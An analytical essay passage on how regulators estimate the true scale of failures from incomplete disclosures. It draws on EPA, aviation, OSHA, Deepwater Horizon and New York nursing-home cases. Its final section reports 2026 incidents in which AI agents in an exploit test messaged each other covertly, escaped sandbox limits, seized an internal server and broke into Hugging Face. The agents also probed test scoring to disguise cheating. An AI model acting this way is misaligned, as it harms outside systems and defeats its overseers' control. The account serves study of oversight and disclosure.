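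The lowest level puts Arlen and Kraakman's idea into practice, because a bank pays less for a mistake if it had reasonable procedures to prevent one. The bank has to prove that its error was inadvertent, which gives it a reason to document those procedures. The highest level applies to false or misleading reports but not to missing ones, so a bank that deliberately files nothing faces at most $20,000 a day under this section.

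A bank may lose less money by ignoring an order to report than by answering honestly or lying. Suppose the Comptroller orders a bank to report its losses on a group of loans. The bank expects that an honest answer would lead him to restrict its business, at a cost of $5 million. It also thinks it can repair the losses within 60 days, after which the answer would do it no harm. Saying nothing for those 60 days would cost $1.2 million in fines, or about $2.4 million if inflation has doubled the daily rate. If the bank lies, and there is a one in ten chance that the Comptroller discovers the lie and fines it $1 million a day for all 60 days, the average cost is $6 million.

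At $20,000 a day, fines would take 250 days to reach $5 million. If the fine started at $20,000 and doubled every day, the total would pass $5 million on the eighth day. The Comptroller has stronger powers than fines, including sending in examiners, and a real bank would have to consider them. But where a daily fine is the main threat, it has to exceed what the firm gains from another day of silence. GM's fine of $7,000 a day in 2014 was almost certainly too small.

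### Evidence from the EPA's Audit Policy

A safe harbour reduces or removes penalties for a firm that reports in time and in full. The EPA has offered one since 1995 under its Audit Policy, which divides a fine into two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one for the money the firm gained from it. Under the version that Pfaff and Sanchirico describe, a firm that finds a violation through a systematic audit can avoid the first part. It must disclose the violation within 21 days without prompting, correct it within 60 days, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. A firm that finds a violation in some other way gets a 75% reduction. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused, or may cause, serious harm.

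By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the EPA's Audit Policy, and the agency called the policy a success. To see what firms were disclosing, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with cases from the EPA's ordinary enforcement in the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations under the Audit Policy, but only 17.0% of those the EPA found itself. The fines proposed before any reduction also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious.

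This does not prove that firms were hiding their emissions. Audits may be better at finding missing forms than leaks, and the policy excluded the most harmful violations. The structure of the discount may also explain some of the difference. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* points out that the EPA does not forgive the part of a fine based on economic gain, so firms benefit most from disclosing violations that earned them little. A company usually saves much less by failing to file a form than by failing to install a filter.

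In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities. They compared how the two groups changed over the next five years.

Accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% at facilities that disclosed, relative to those that did not, or by about 0.35 releases a year from an average of 1.7. Inspections fell by 17%. Among facilities with clean records, both releases and inspections fell by 23%, but Toffel and Short found no clear change in either at facilities with recent violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the published version of the study, again found that firms improved after disclosing.

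Because of the matching, this is fairly good evidence that disclosure can identify firms that are becoming safer, but weaker evidence that the safe harbour caused the improvement. A new manager might both disclose old violations and repair the equipment, and matching on past inspections would not account for that. The facilities also reported their own releases, so one that had become less candid would look cleaner. Neither study compares similar firms with and without the safe harbour, so neither can show how many disclosures it produced. Toffel and Short cite earlier research in which facilities were more likely to disclose after closer regulatory scrutiny, as the reporting inequality predicts when p rises.

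### Evidence from aviation

The United States has a more generous safe harbour for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. They can report mistakes and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run the system since 1976 because people were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports.

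The FAA will generally not fine or suspend a person who reported a violation to NASA within ten days, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who makes a mistake therefore has a strong reason to report it, since the report takes a few minutes and can spare the pilot a penalty.

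The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes in large numbers when r is close to zero. The number of reports cannot show what share of mistakes people report, because nobody knows the total, and an increase may mean more incidents or more willingness to report them. It also cannot separate the effect of confidentiality from that of protection against penalties.

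The results may not carry over to companies, which, unlike pilots, have to worry that a report will frighten customers or start a shareholder lawsuit. A regulator handling an emergency also needs to know which firm is failing, so it cannot remove the names before reading the report. A similar system could still work for near misses, where officials mainly want to learn about a hazard before it hurts anyone.

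### Evidence from severe workplace injuries

A duty to report does not guarantee reports, even of events as obvious as an amputation. Since 2015, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required employers to report within 24 hours any work injury that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay. Michaels (2016), then head of OSHA, explains in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* that the agency had often investigated a death and found a history of serious injuries at the same workplace.

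Employers reported 7,636 hospitalisations and 2,644 amputations in the first year, according to *OSHA Injury Report Doesn’t Give Whole Story* (2016), an article by the Teamsters, an American trade union. From 2015 to 2021, OSHA received 70,206 reports under a programme that covered about half of the US workforce.

Many more injuries probably went unreported. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2018), which audits OSHA, cited estimates that employers fail to report at least half of severe injuries. If that was true in the first year, employers reported roughly 10,000 of at least 20,000 severe injuries. The National Safety Council's *OSHA Severe Injury Reports* also warns that OSHA's data are not meant to be statistically representative.

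Under the programme, OSHA let many employers investigate reported injuries themselves instead of inspecting every workplace, which should have made reporting less burdensome. The Inspector General counted 14,834 employer investigations and 10,475 OSHA inspections. Even so, about half or more of the injuries apparently went unreported. This suggests that a lighter response to reports is not enough by itself, but there was no comparison group, and reporting might have been even lower if OSHA had inspected every workplace that reported an injury. The estimate also does not show how many employers hid injuries and how many did not know they had to report them.

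The Inspector General blamed inconsistent penalties for late reports and a lack of guidance and training for OSHA staff in detecting under-reporting. The lack of guidance and training keeps the chance of detection low, and the inconsistent penalties mean that an employer may lose nothing by waiting.

Penalising every late report, however, could discourage employers that have missed the 24-hour deadline from reporting at all. If the fine for lateness is $5,000, the fine for never reporting is $10,000 and OSHA discovers one unreported injury in five, never reporting costs $2,000 on average, so the employer will keep quiet. OSHA could reduce the fine for reports that are only a few days late, or raise the fine for never reporting. It could also find more unreported injuries by comparing employers' reports with hospital records and insurance claims.

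## Estimating the true scale from incomplete reports

A regulator with an incomplete report can often estimate how many cases are missing if it knows how the firm produced its count. There are several simple methods, but each relies on an assumption about the cases nobody has found, and in an emergency that assumption is often wrong.

### Correcting for the search

A firm that has found 12 cases has usually looked through only some of its records, and has probably missed some cases in those. Coverage is the share of the relevant records that it has searched. Recall is the share of the true cases in the searched records that the search found. The correction is

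true cases ≈ cases found / (coverage × recall)

Suppose a cloud company searches 40% of its logs for break-ins and finds 12. If the search catches 60% of the break-ins in those logs, they contained 12 / 0.6 = 20 break-ins. If the other logs are similar, there were 20 / 0.4 = 50 break-ins altogether.

A firm can easily count coverage, but it has to test its search to estimate recall, the share of cases in the records that the search finds. It can plant known cases in the records and see how many the search finds. It can also have people closely read a random sample of the records, then check how many of the cases they found had also turned up in the search. AI developers need both coverage and recall when they search their agents' logs after an incident, and a regulator can order them to report both figures along with the number of cases found.

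Even if both figures are exactly right, finding 12 cases when each had a 24% chance of being found is compatible with a true total of about 30 to 80. If recall is really 30%, the estimate doubles from 50 to 100.

The method fails when the unsearched records differ from the searched ones, and firms rarely search at random. A firm that starts where it expects trouble will find most cases early, which makes the estimate too high. A firm that starts with the records that are easiest to read may leave the most badly damaged systems until last, which makes the estimate too low.

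The same difficulty arises in counting birds killed by oil. *Avian injury quantification using the Shoreline Deposition Model and model sensitivities* reports that after the *Hamilton Trader* spill in 1970, investigators multiplied the average number of dead and oiled birds seen in shoreline surveys by the length of shoreline nobody had searched. That works if birds wash up equally often on the unsearched beaches, but it leaves out birds that sank at sea. A regulator can test whether a firm's unsearched records differ from the searched ones by making the firm search a small random sample of the rest early on, though this would still miss incidents that were never recorded.

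### Comparing two lists

If the regulator knows neither coverage nor recall, it may still have a second source, such as customer complaints or hospital records. It can then use capture-recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. With n1 cases on one list, n2 on the other and m on both, the total is

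N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

In a hypothetical example, a firm reports 60 incidents and outsiders report 25, with 15 on both lists. The firm reported 15 of the outsiders' 25 incidents, or 60%. If it also reported about 60% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 70 incidents, so about 30 are on neither.

The formula is erratic when the overlap is small, and useless when there is none, because it then divides by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

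N ≈ (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 98 in the example, with a 95% range of roughly 73 to 123. The correction matters more for short lists. If the firm reports ten incidents, outsiders report five, and only one incident appears on both lists, the simple formula gives 50 and Chapman's gives 32.

Both formulas assume that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, easily noticed incidents tend to appear on both. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 50 conspicuous and 50 obscure, and that the firm and the outsiders each notice 80% of the conspicuous ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 50 incidents. The overlap is 34, of which 32 are conspicuous, and the estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. This is too low because the outsiders' list is mostly conspicuous incidents, and the firm noticed 68% of that list but only 50% of all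 incidents. If the regulator can sort the incidents by type, it can estimate each type separately, which here gives the correct figure of 50 for each.

A firm can also lower the estimate by admitting every incident that outsiders already know about and hiding some of the others. All 25 of the outsiders' incidents will then be on its list, and the estimate will be 60 × 25 / 25 = 60, the number the firm reported. The regulator should therefore obtain the firm's list before revealing what outsiders have found. Poor matching makes the estimate too high. If officials fail to recognise five of the 15 shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

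### Correcting for reporting delay

Reports of recent events are still arriving when the regulator needs a total. If it knows how quickly reports usually arrive, it can calculate

true events ≈ reports so far / share normally reported by this time

If firms normally report a quarter of events within 30 days, ten reports of events that happened 30 days ago suggest that 40 occurred. The regulator should make a separate estimate for each week or month, because firms have had less time to report newer events.

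The share may change during an emergency. Staff busy with repairs may report more slowly than usual, while a firm that has just received an order may report faster. Past records also contain only events that someone eventually reported, so the method cannot account for events that nobody ever reports.

The correction can vary widely, even between outages at the same company. After Optus's 2023 outage, its count of failed emergency calls grew about twelvefold. In September 2025, its first figure was ten. Multiplying that by twelve would have given an official an estimate of 120, which was far below the later count of 455 but still reason not to rely on the first figure.

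### When a random audit finds nothing

A firm may say that it has found every case, and the regulator may check a random sample of its records and find no more. If a share p of all records contains a case, the chance that n randomly chosen records all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of about

p ≤ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

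Suppose inspectors check 300 of a firm's million records and find no cases of a problem. They can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the records contain a case, but that still allows for up to 10,000 cases. To lower that limit to ten, they would have to check 300,000 records. Sampling is therefore a poor way to rule out rare, catastrophic problems, though it can rule out common ones with few checks.

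The bound also assumes that inspectors recognise every case they see. If they recognise only 60%, it rises to 5/n, or 1.7% in this example. The bound means very little if the firm chooses the records, or if all 300 come from the same three customers.

### Worst-case bounds

Sometimes a regulator can't defend any estimate because nobody knows how good the search was or how the missing cases differ from the reported ones. It can still work out the largest total that the known facts allow. Suppose a hospital has reliably checked 400 of its 1,000 computers and found 12 infected. The other 600 could all be clean or all be infected, so the total is between 12 and 612. If records show that 500 of the unchecked computers were switched off during the attack and could not have been infected, the upper limit falls to 112.

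Such a range may be too wide to guide a decision, and people can easily mistake its upper end for a forecast. It is also only as reliable as the facts behind it, which often come from the firm. All these problems arose in 2010, when the US government had to estimate how much oil was escaping from a well a mile under the sea.

### Deepwater Horizon: the official estimates

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The rig sank two days later. Oil flowed from the well until BP closed it with a cap on 15 July. BP and federal agencies managed the response jointly through the Unified Command.

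A presidential commission later investigated the spill. Its staff traced the official estimates in a draft paper, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*:

| Date in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels a day) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 8,000 | Coast Guard statement before the rig sank |
| 23 April | No leak | Robots had inspected the wellhead, but not the whole riser, the pipe that had led up to the rig |
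| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently came from BP, without supporting documents |
| 28 April | 5,000 | One scientist's rough calculation |
| 27 May | 12,000–19,000, possibly 25,000 | Aerial images, video and collected oil |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | Experts' pooled estimates from video |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | Video, acoustic and pressure measurements |
| 2 August | 62,000 at the start, falling to 53,000 (each ±10%) | Pressure readings and a model of the reservoir |

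The figure of 5,000 lasted for a month. It apparently came from a one-page note by a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), who had watched the oil leaving the broken end of the riser. He assumed an opening 40 centimetres across, a speed of 15 centimetres a second, and a mixture that was half oil:

π × (0.2 m)² × 0.15 m/s × 0.5 ≈ 0.0094 m³/s ≈ 5,100 barrels a day

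In his note, he allowed for speeds between 7 and 30 centimetres a second, giving a range of about 2,400 to 10,200 barrels. He left out a second leak, at a kink in the riser. He described the figure as very rough and sent it to warn officials that the flow was several times higher than 1,000 barrels. The Unified Command announced the figure to the public without the assumptions behind it.

Outside scientists came much closer once they had data. On 12 May BP released a 30-second video of the leak, and within a day at least three researchers had produced far higher estimates. Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, used software that tracks the billows in a plume from frame to frame. His result implied about 36,000 barrels of oil a day from the end of the riser alone. After BP released a video of the second leak, he raised his total to about 50,000. BP said nobody could estimate the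 flow accurately.

The government had worst-case figures, and responders said they were preparing for the worst case, but they never published the number. BP's drilling permit gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, but a senior official told the commission's staff that the Coast Guard did not find that figure credible. By early May BP had lowered its worst case to 60,000, and it gave members of Congress the same maximum. The government's final estimate for the first day of the spill was 62,200, slightly above BP's maximum.

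### What BP knew

BP had much better information than it disclosed. The SEC's *Complaint* (2012) lists 16 estimates or pieces of data BP had by 24 May that pointed to flows above 5,000 barrels a day. By 22 April, a BP engineer had modelled flows of 64,000 to 146,000 barrels a day, depending on the oil's path through the well. On 27 April, another used temperatures along the riser to estimate 5,000 to 22,000. A contractor's model on 9 May gave 37,000 to 87,000, and a 16 May calculation from falling pressure gave 86,600.

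These figures varied so much that BP could honestly have said it did not know the flow. Instead, it kept repeating 5,000, which was at or near the bottom of its engineers' ranges. The SEC alleged that a senior executive with no experience with such calculations first consulted Wikipedia, then built spreadsheets full of errors that produced a "best guess" of 5,000 to 6,000.

The company's and the government's figures were also not independent, though they seemed to confirm each other. According to the SEC, the Unified Command raised its estimate to 5,000 barrels a day partly because another BP executive had told it the flow was between 1,000 and 5,000. On 4 May BP told investors that NOAA's estimate was 5,000. The figures agreed much as two lists of incidents overlap when one is copied from the other.

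By late May, the oil BP was collecting was enough to show that the estimate of 5,000 barrels a day was too low. BP had pushed a tube into the broken riser to collect some of the oil. On 24 May the tube collected about 6,100 barrels while more oil escaped around it. In a letter to a congressional committee dated the same day, BP suggested that 5,000 was the "most scientifically informed judgment".

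### The Flow Rate Technical Group

On 19 May the government set up the Flow Rate Technical Group, a team of federal and university scientists that included Wereley. Marcia McNutt, director of the US Geological Survey, led it. BP's only role was to supply raw data. The group's first estimate, announced in the Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing* (2010), combined three methods.

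One team used aircraft images from 17 May to estimate that 130,000 to 270,000 barrels of oil were on the surface. After allowing for oil that had evaporated or that crews had removed, it estimated a flow of 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day. The aircraft could photograph only part of the slick in a day, so the team had to assume that the rest was similar.

Another team measured the speed of the plume on video, and its members' estimates of the minimum flow ranged from 12,000 to 25,000 barrels a day.

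The last method started from the collection tube, whose meter showed 8,000 barrels a day on 25 May. Adding at least 10% for oil escaping around the tube gave 8,800, and adding the leak at the kink gave a minimum of about 11,000.

The group announced that only 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day was consistent with all three methods. This was misleading, because two of the methods gave only minimums, and a minimum of 12,000 does not rule out a flow of 60,000. The upper limit of 19,000 came entirely from the aerial survey, which could not detect oil that never reached the surface. McNutt, Camilli and colleagues (2012), in *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill*, later concluded that just over two million barrels had stayed in the deep sea, about half of the oil that entered the Gulf. A few members of the video team had calculated maximums, several of them above 50,000.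 The group left these out because it considered the video too poor to support a reliable upper limit.

Better instruments resolved most of the disagreement. On 31 May a team from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution measured the plume with sonar and an acoustic device that detects how fast fluid moves. The government published the result on 10 June in cubic metres per second, which is seemingly why the press overlooked it. It was equivalent to 65,000 to 125,000 barrels a day of oil and gas combined. The team later found that 43.7% of the mixture was oil and refined its estimate to 59,200 barrels of oil a day. BP had contacted Woods Hole on 1 May about work that would have included measuring the flow, but cancelled the work to concentrate on containing the oil.

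In June, two federal departments also directed BP to provide precise pressure readings from inside and outside the cap that was collecting some of the oil, according to the Department of the Interior's *Admiral Allen, Dr. McNutt Provide Updates on Progress of Scientific Teams*. A sensor was in place on 13 June, and two days later the official range rose to 35,000 to 60,000 barrels a day. The order worked well because federal scientists could interpret the readings themselves, without relying much on BP's opinion of the flow.

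When BP closed the well in July, the pressure was about 2,000 pounds per square inch lower than expected, which showed how far the reservoir had drained. Federal scientists used this to estimate that 4.9 million barrels of oil had flowed from the well, plus or minus 10%, including oil BP captured before it reached the sea.

In its final report, the group judged the acoustic method the most accurate and video the quickest, according to the Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011). Models of the well gave widely varying results. In *Assessment of Flow Rate Estimates for the Deepwater Horizon*, Guthrie, Pawar and Oldenburg found that the biggest source of uncertainty in such models was which path the oil took through the well. More computing could not determine the path without evidence from the well.

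The group's summaries also left out some disagreement. In July the video team reported a consensus of 35,000 to 45,000 barrels a day, possibly 50,000. Some members had tracked features of the plume by eye and, according to a later misconduct complaint against the team's leader, estimated 50,000 to 60,000. Their results appeared only in the 200 pages of appendices. NOAA's *Report of Determining Official* (2012) dismissed the complaint because decision-makers had also received the appendices, though one of the three reviewers had wanted parts of the complaint investigated further. Even if there was no misconduct, an official who read only the summary would have missed the estimates closest to the final figure.

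### The court's figure and the penalties

BP had a strong financial interest in a low total, because the maximum civil penalty under the Clean Water Act depends on the number of barrels spilled. At trial in 2013, the government argued for a spill of 4.19 million barrels and BP for 2.45 million, both excluding the 810,000 barrels that BP had captured.

One dispute was over which rock samples BP had tested. BP's expert calculated the total spilled from the reservoir's size, its change in pressure, and how easily its rock and fluids compress. His figure for the rock came from laboratory tests. The government objected that 21 of the 44 rock samples had been too fragile to test, and that BP had tested only three of the stronger ones. Stronger rock compresses less, so the tests would have made the spill look smaller. During the spill response, BP had used a compressibility figure almost twice as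 high.

The U.S. District Court (2015) found that 4.0 million barrels had left the reservoir and 3.19 million had entered the Gulf. Judge Carl Barbier wrote that nobody could know the amount precisely, and he did not set out a calculation. His total is close to the midpoint between the two sides' figures. It is a legal finding made to set a penalty, and it gives little reason to prefer 4.0 million to the scientists' 4.9 million.

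According to Bellona, an environmental group, the finding allowed a penalty of up to $13.7 billion, or about $4,300 a barrel. At that rate, the difference between the two sides' estimates was worth about $7.5 billion in potential penalties. BP later settled the civil penalty for $5.5 billion.

BP also paid for misstating the flow. It pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress and admitted that a senior executive had withheld documents and manipulated estimates, according to the Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. The $4 billion sentence covered 14 criminal counts, 11 of them for manslaughter, so it does not show what the obstruction alone cost. BP paid the SEC a separate $525 million for misleading investors, according to Khuzami (2012), *Remarks During News Conference About Enforcement Actions Against BP*. Prosecutors had less success against individuals.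 In 2015 a jury acquitted David Rainey, a former vice president, of making false statements to investigators, and Courthouse News reported that the judge had already dismissed a charge of obstructing Congress.

Barbier concluded that BP had lied about the flow, but he was not persuaded that the lies had delayed capping the well. McNutt had testified that nobody in the government had any confidence in the 5,000 figure. The government nonetheless kept it as the official estimate until 27 May. The commission's staff thought this had reduced public trust in officials, who needed that trust when they later said that beaches and seafood were safe.

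### New York's nursing homes: a definition gap

New York's count of nursing-home deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 was too low because of the counting rule, a problem that better instruments would not have corrected. The state's published figure included residents who died in their nursing homes but left out those who died after being sent to hospital.

No formula for missing cases can fix a count that excludes a whole category, so the regulator has to ask for that category. If two lists both leave out hospital deaths, for example, they may match perfectly, and the capture-recapture estimate of missing deaths would then be zero.

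New York lawmakers had asked for almost a year how many nursing home residents had died in hospital, according to ProPublica's *Cuomo Undercounted Nursing Home Deaths by as Much as 50%, Report Finds*. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, obtained part of the count by asking 62 homes, about a tenth of the total, how many of their residents had died on site and in hospital. She reported in January 2021 that the state might have undercounted nursing home deaths by as much as 50%.

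Her survey also shows that the rule caused most of the discrepancy. According to AARP, which represents older Americans, the 62 homes reported 1,266 deaths on site, only 3% more than the 1,229 the state had published for them. But the totals hid larger errors at individual homes. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New York AG finds COVID-19 nursing home deaths vastly underreported* describes one home that had told the state about 11 deaths on site but told the Attorney General about 27, plus 13 in hospital. Counting hospital deaths would have added the 13, but not the 16 on-site deaths missing from the home's report to the state.

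The health commissioner, Howard Zucker, denied that there was an undercount. He said the state had included every death in its overall total and the argument was only about where to count them, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *AG report* (2021). This was a fair point about the overall death toll, but it did not help anyone judge how dangerous nursing homes were, or how New York's compared with those in other states. On the same day, Zucker released the number of residents who had died in hospital for the first time. They accounted for 3,829, or 39%, of the 9,786 confirmed deaths among residents, according to New York NOW's *NY May Have Undercounted Nursing Home Deaths By 50%, State AG Says*.

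An audit by the state comptroller in March 2022 compared 13,147 deaths with the 9,076 the state had reported between April 2020 and February 2021, according to The Washington Times (2022). The health department had repeatedly changed which deaths it included, with almost no public explanation. The auditors thought poor data might explain the gap at first and a deliberate decision might explain it later, according to WBFO's *State comptroller confirms under-reporting of pandemic nursing home deaths during Cuomo administration* (2022). A definition gap can become a disclosure gap when officials know what a rule leaves out and keep using it because the result is convenient. The auditors could not establish a final total, partly because the department would not give them a breakdown of the residents who had died, according to WRFA's *State Audit*.

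### How to state an estimate while the failure is still running

A regulator that publishes an early estimate should keep three numbers apart: the confirmed count, the likely range, and the figure it is using to plan. In the cloud company example, it could say:

> At 18:00 on Tuesday the company had confirmed 12 break-ins after searching 40% of its logs. We estimate a total of between 30 and 80. This assumes that the search catches 60% of break-ins and that the remaining logs are similar. We have not yet checked either assumption. If the search catches only 30%, and break-ins are twice as common in the remaining logs, the total would be about 160, and we are preparing for that number. These figures exclude failed attempts. We will publish a new estimate at 18:00 on Thursday.

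The planning figure belongs in a separate sentence because it serves a different purpose. The commission's staff suggested that publishing the worst case in 2010 might have reassured people that officials understood how large the spill could be, and might have made the national response more urgent. NOAA reportedly wanted to publish some of its worst-case models, but the White House budget office refused. Secrecy is justified in some emergencies. For example, if a bank supervisor announces how much money depositors might withdraw, more depositors may withdraw their money. The supervisor can instead give the figure to the other authorities in confidence.

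The regulator should always label a minimum as a minimum, since readers will otherwise take it for the likely total, as happened with the video team's figures. If experts disagree, the summary should give the highest and lowest credible estimates as well as the consensus. The regulator should use units the public already knows, and say which figures came from the firm and which it has checked itself. It should also publish the data and the method where this would not help an attacker. Outside scientists were able to show from just a short video that the official estimate of the oil flow was far too low.

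An obvious correction should not wait for a scheduled update. On 19 and 20 May, BP's tube was collecting about 5,000 barrels a day while more oil escaped around it, yet the official estimate stayed at 5,000 for another week. The Unified Command could have announced on 20 May that the flow was higher than 5,000, even though nobody yet knew by how much.

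## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who knew what, and when

In 2026, AI agents broke into or misused computer systems outside the companies that built the agents. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had told these agents to touch those systems, and the public usually heard about the incidents weeks or months later. The companies and outside researchers have since published enough dates to show roughly who knew what before the public did.

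### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They did so during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

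The first signs came from earlier training runs. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents that were supposed to work separately began on 12 May to leave one another notes in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet from environments meant to block it. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

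On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to this decision. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and the next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI says that even then the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

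OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July. The next day it told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the software flaw the agents had used. This followed security teams' established practice of reporting flaws to the maker, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for reporting that agents had ignored their limits. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

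On 9 July agents entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own role.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, which the agents were by then also attacking. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If Hugging Face already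 had that name on 17 July, the two companies could have made the link three days earlier by comparing evidence. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

The delay from 11 to 19 July was in detecting the incident. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run them on this test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI tuned its current monitors using information from the incident that no monitor would have had in July.

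The earlier delay is harder to classify. Some employees knew in late May that agents were getting onto the internet, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not know. If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 6 July whether its agents had escaped their limits, the response leaders might have given an incomplete answer in good faith. That answer would still have failed the completeness standard, because the company could have found out by asking its own research teams. To an outsider, this would be a disclosure gap even if nobody intended to hide anything.

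### OpenAI's first account and its corrections

OpenAI published its first account a day after making the link, faster than most of the firms in earlier sections. OpenAI (2026) accepted that its models were responsible, named one of them and called its findings preliminary. But it did not mention the observations in late May, the alert of 27 June or the takeover of Artifactory. It said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have concluded that there had been no earlier warning.

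The May observation may not have reached the people who wrote the post. They are more likely to have known about the takeover of Artifactory, because OpenAI had discovered it and opened a security incident only 16 days before the post. The fuller history came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first account. In July, The Decoder could say only that at least a week had passed between the agents' misbehaviour and OpenAI noticing it. Counting from 26 May, the interval was 55 days.

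The first account also seems to have been wrong about the agents' goal. It said all the evidence suggested that they were trying to get the test's solutions, but outside reviewers later found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could make cheating look legitimate. This looks like an honest error of a kind common in early reports. On 28 July OpenAI also corrected the impression that it had planned to release the more capable of the two models, and added that agents had used accounts on four other services.

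Critics wanted OpenAI to disclose more, and sooner. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

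OpenAI accepted blame in two publications on 26 August, in slightly different terms. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". The post adds that the incident should never have happened and that weak internal escalation contributed to it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

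### What METR and Redwood Research reviewed

OpenAI also let in outsiders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company and describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment for the assessment.

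They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some recognised that the attack was unethical or outside their task but joined anyway, largely to help the other agents.

The agreement with OpenAI limited the review to seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The reviewers did not examine:

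- the earlier incidents in training, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems
- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

So the review is good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but it doesn't show when OpenAI's staff knew about it. Fortune (2026) reported criticism of this arrangement after the next incident became public, noting that OpenAI had set the terms itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

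The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for their data, and the first batch was too small. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did), which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it added 1,196 more, chosen because the agents had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say the extra material led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

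They then tested how much they were still missing by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had sent them. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had missing parts, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity. An outside reviewer who relies on a company's selection of records needs a check like this, and few of the earlier cases had one.

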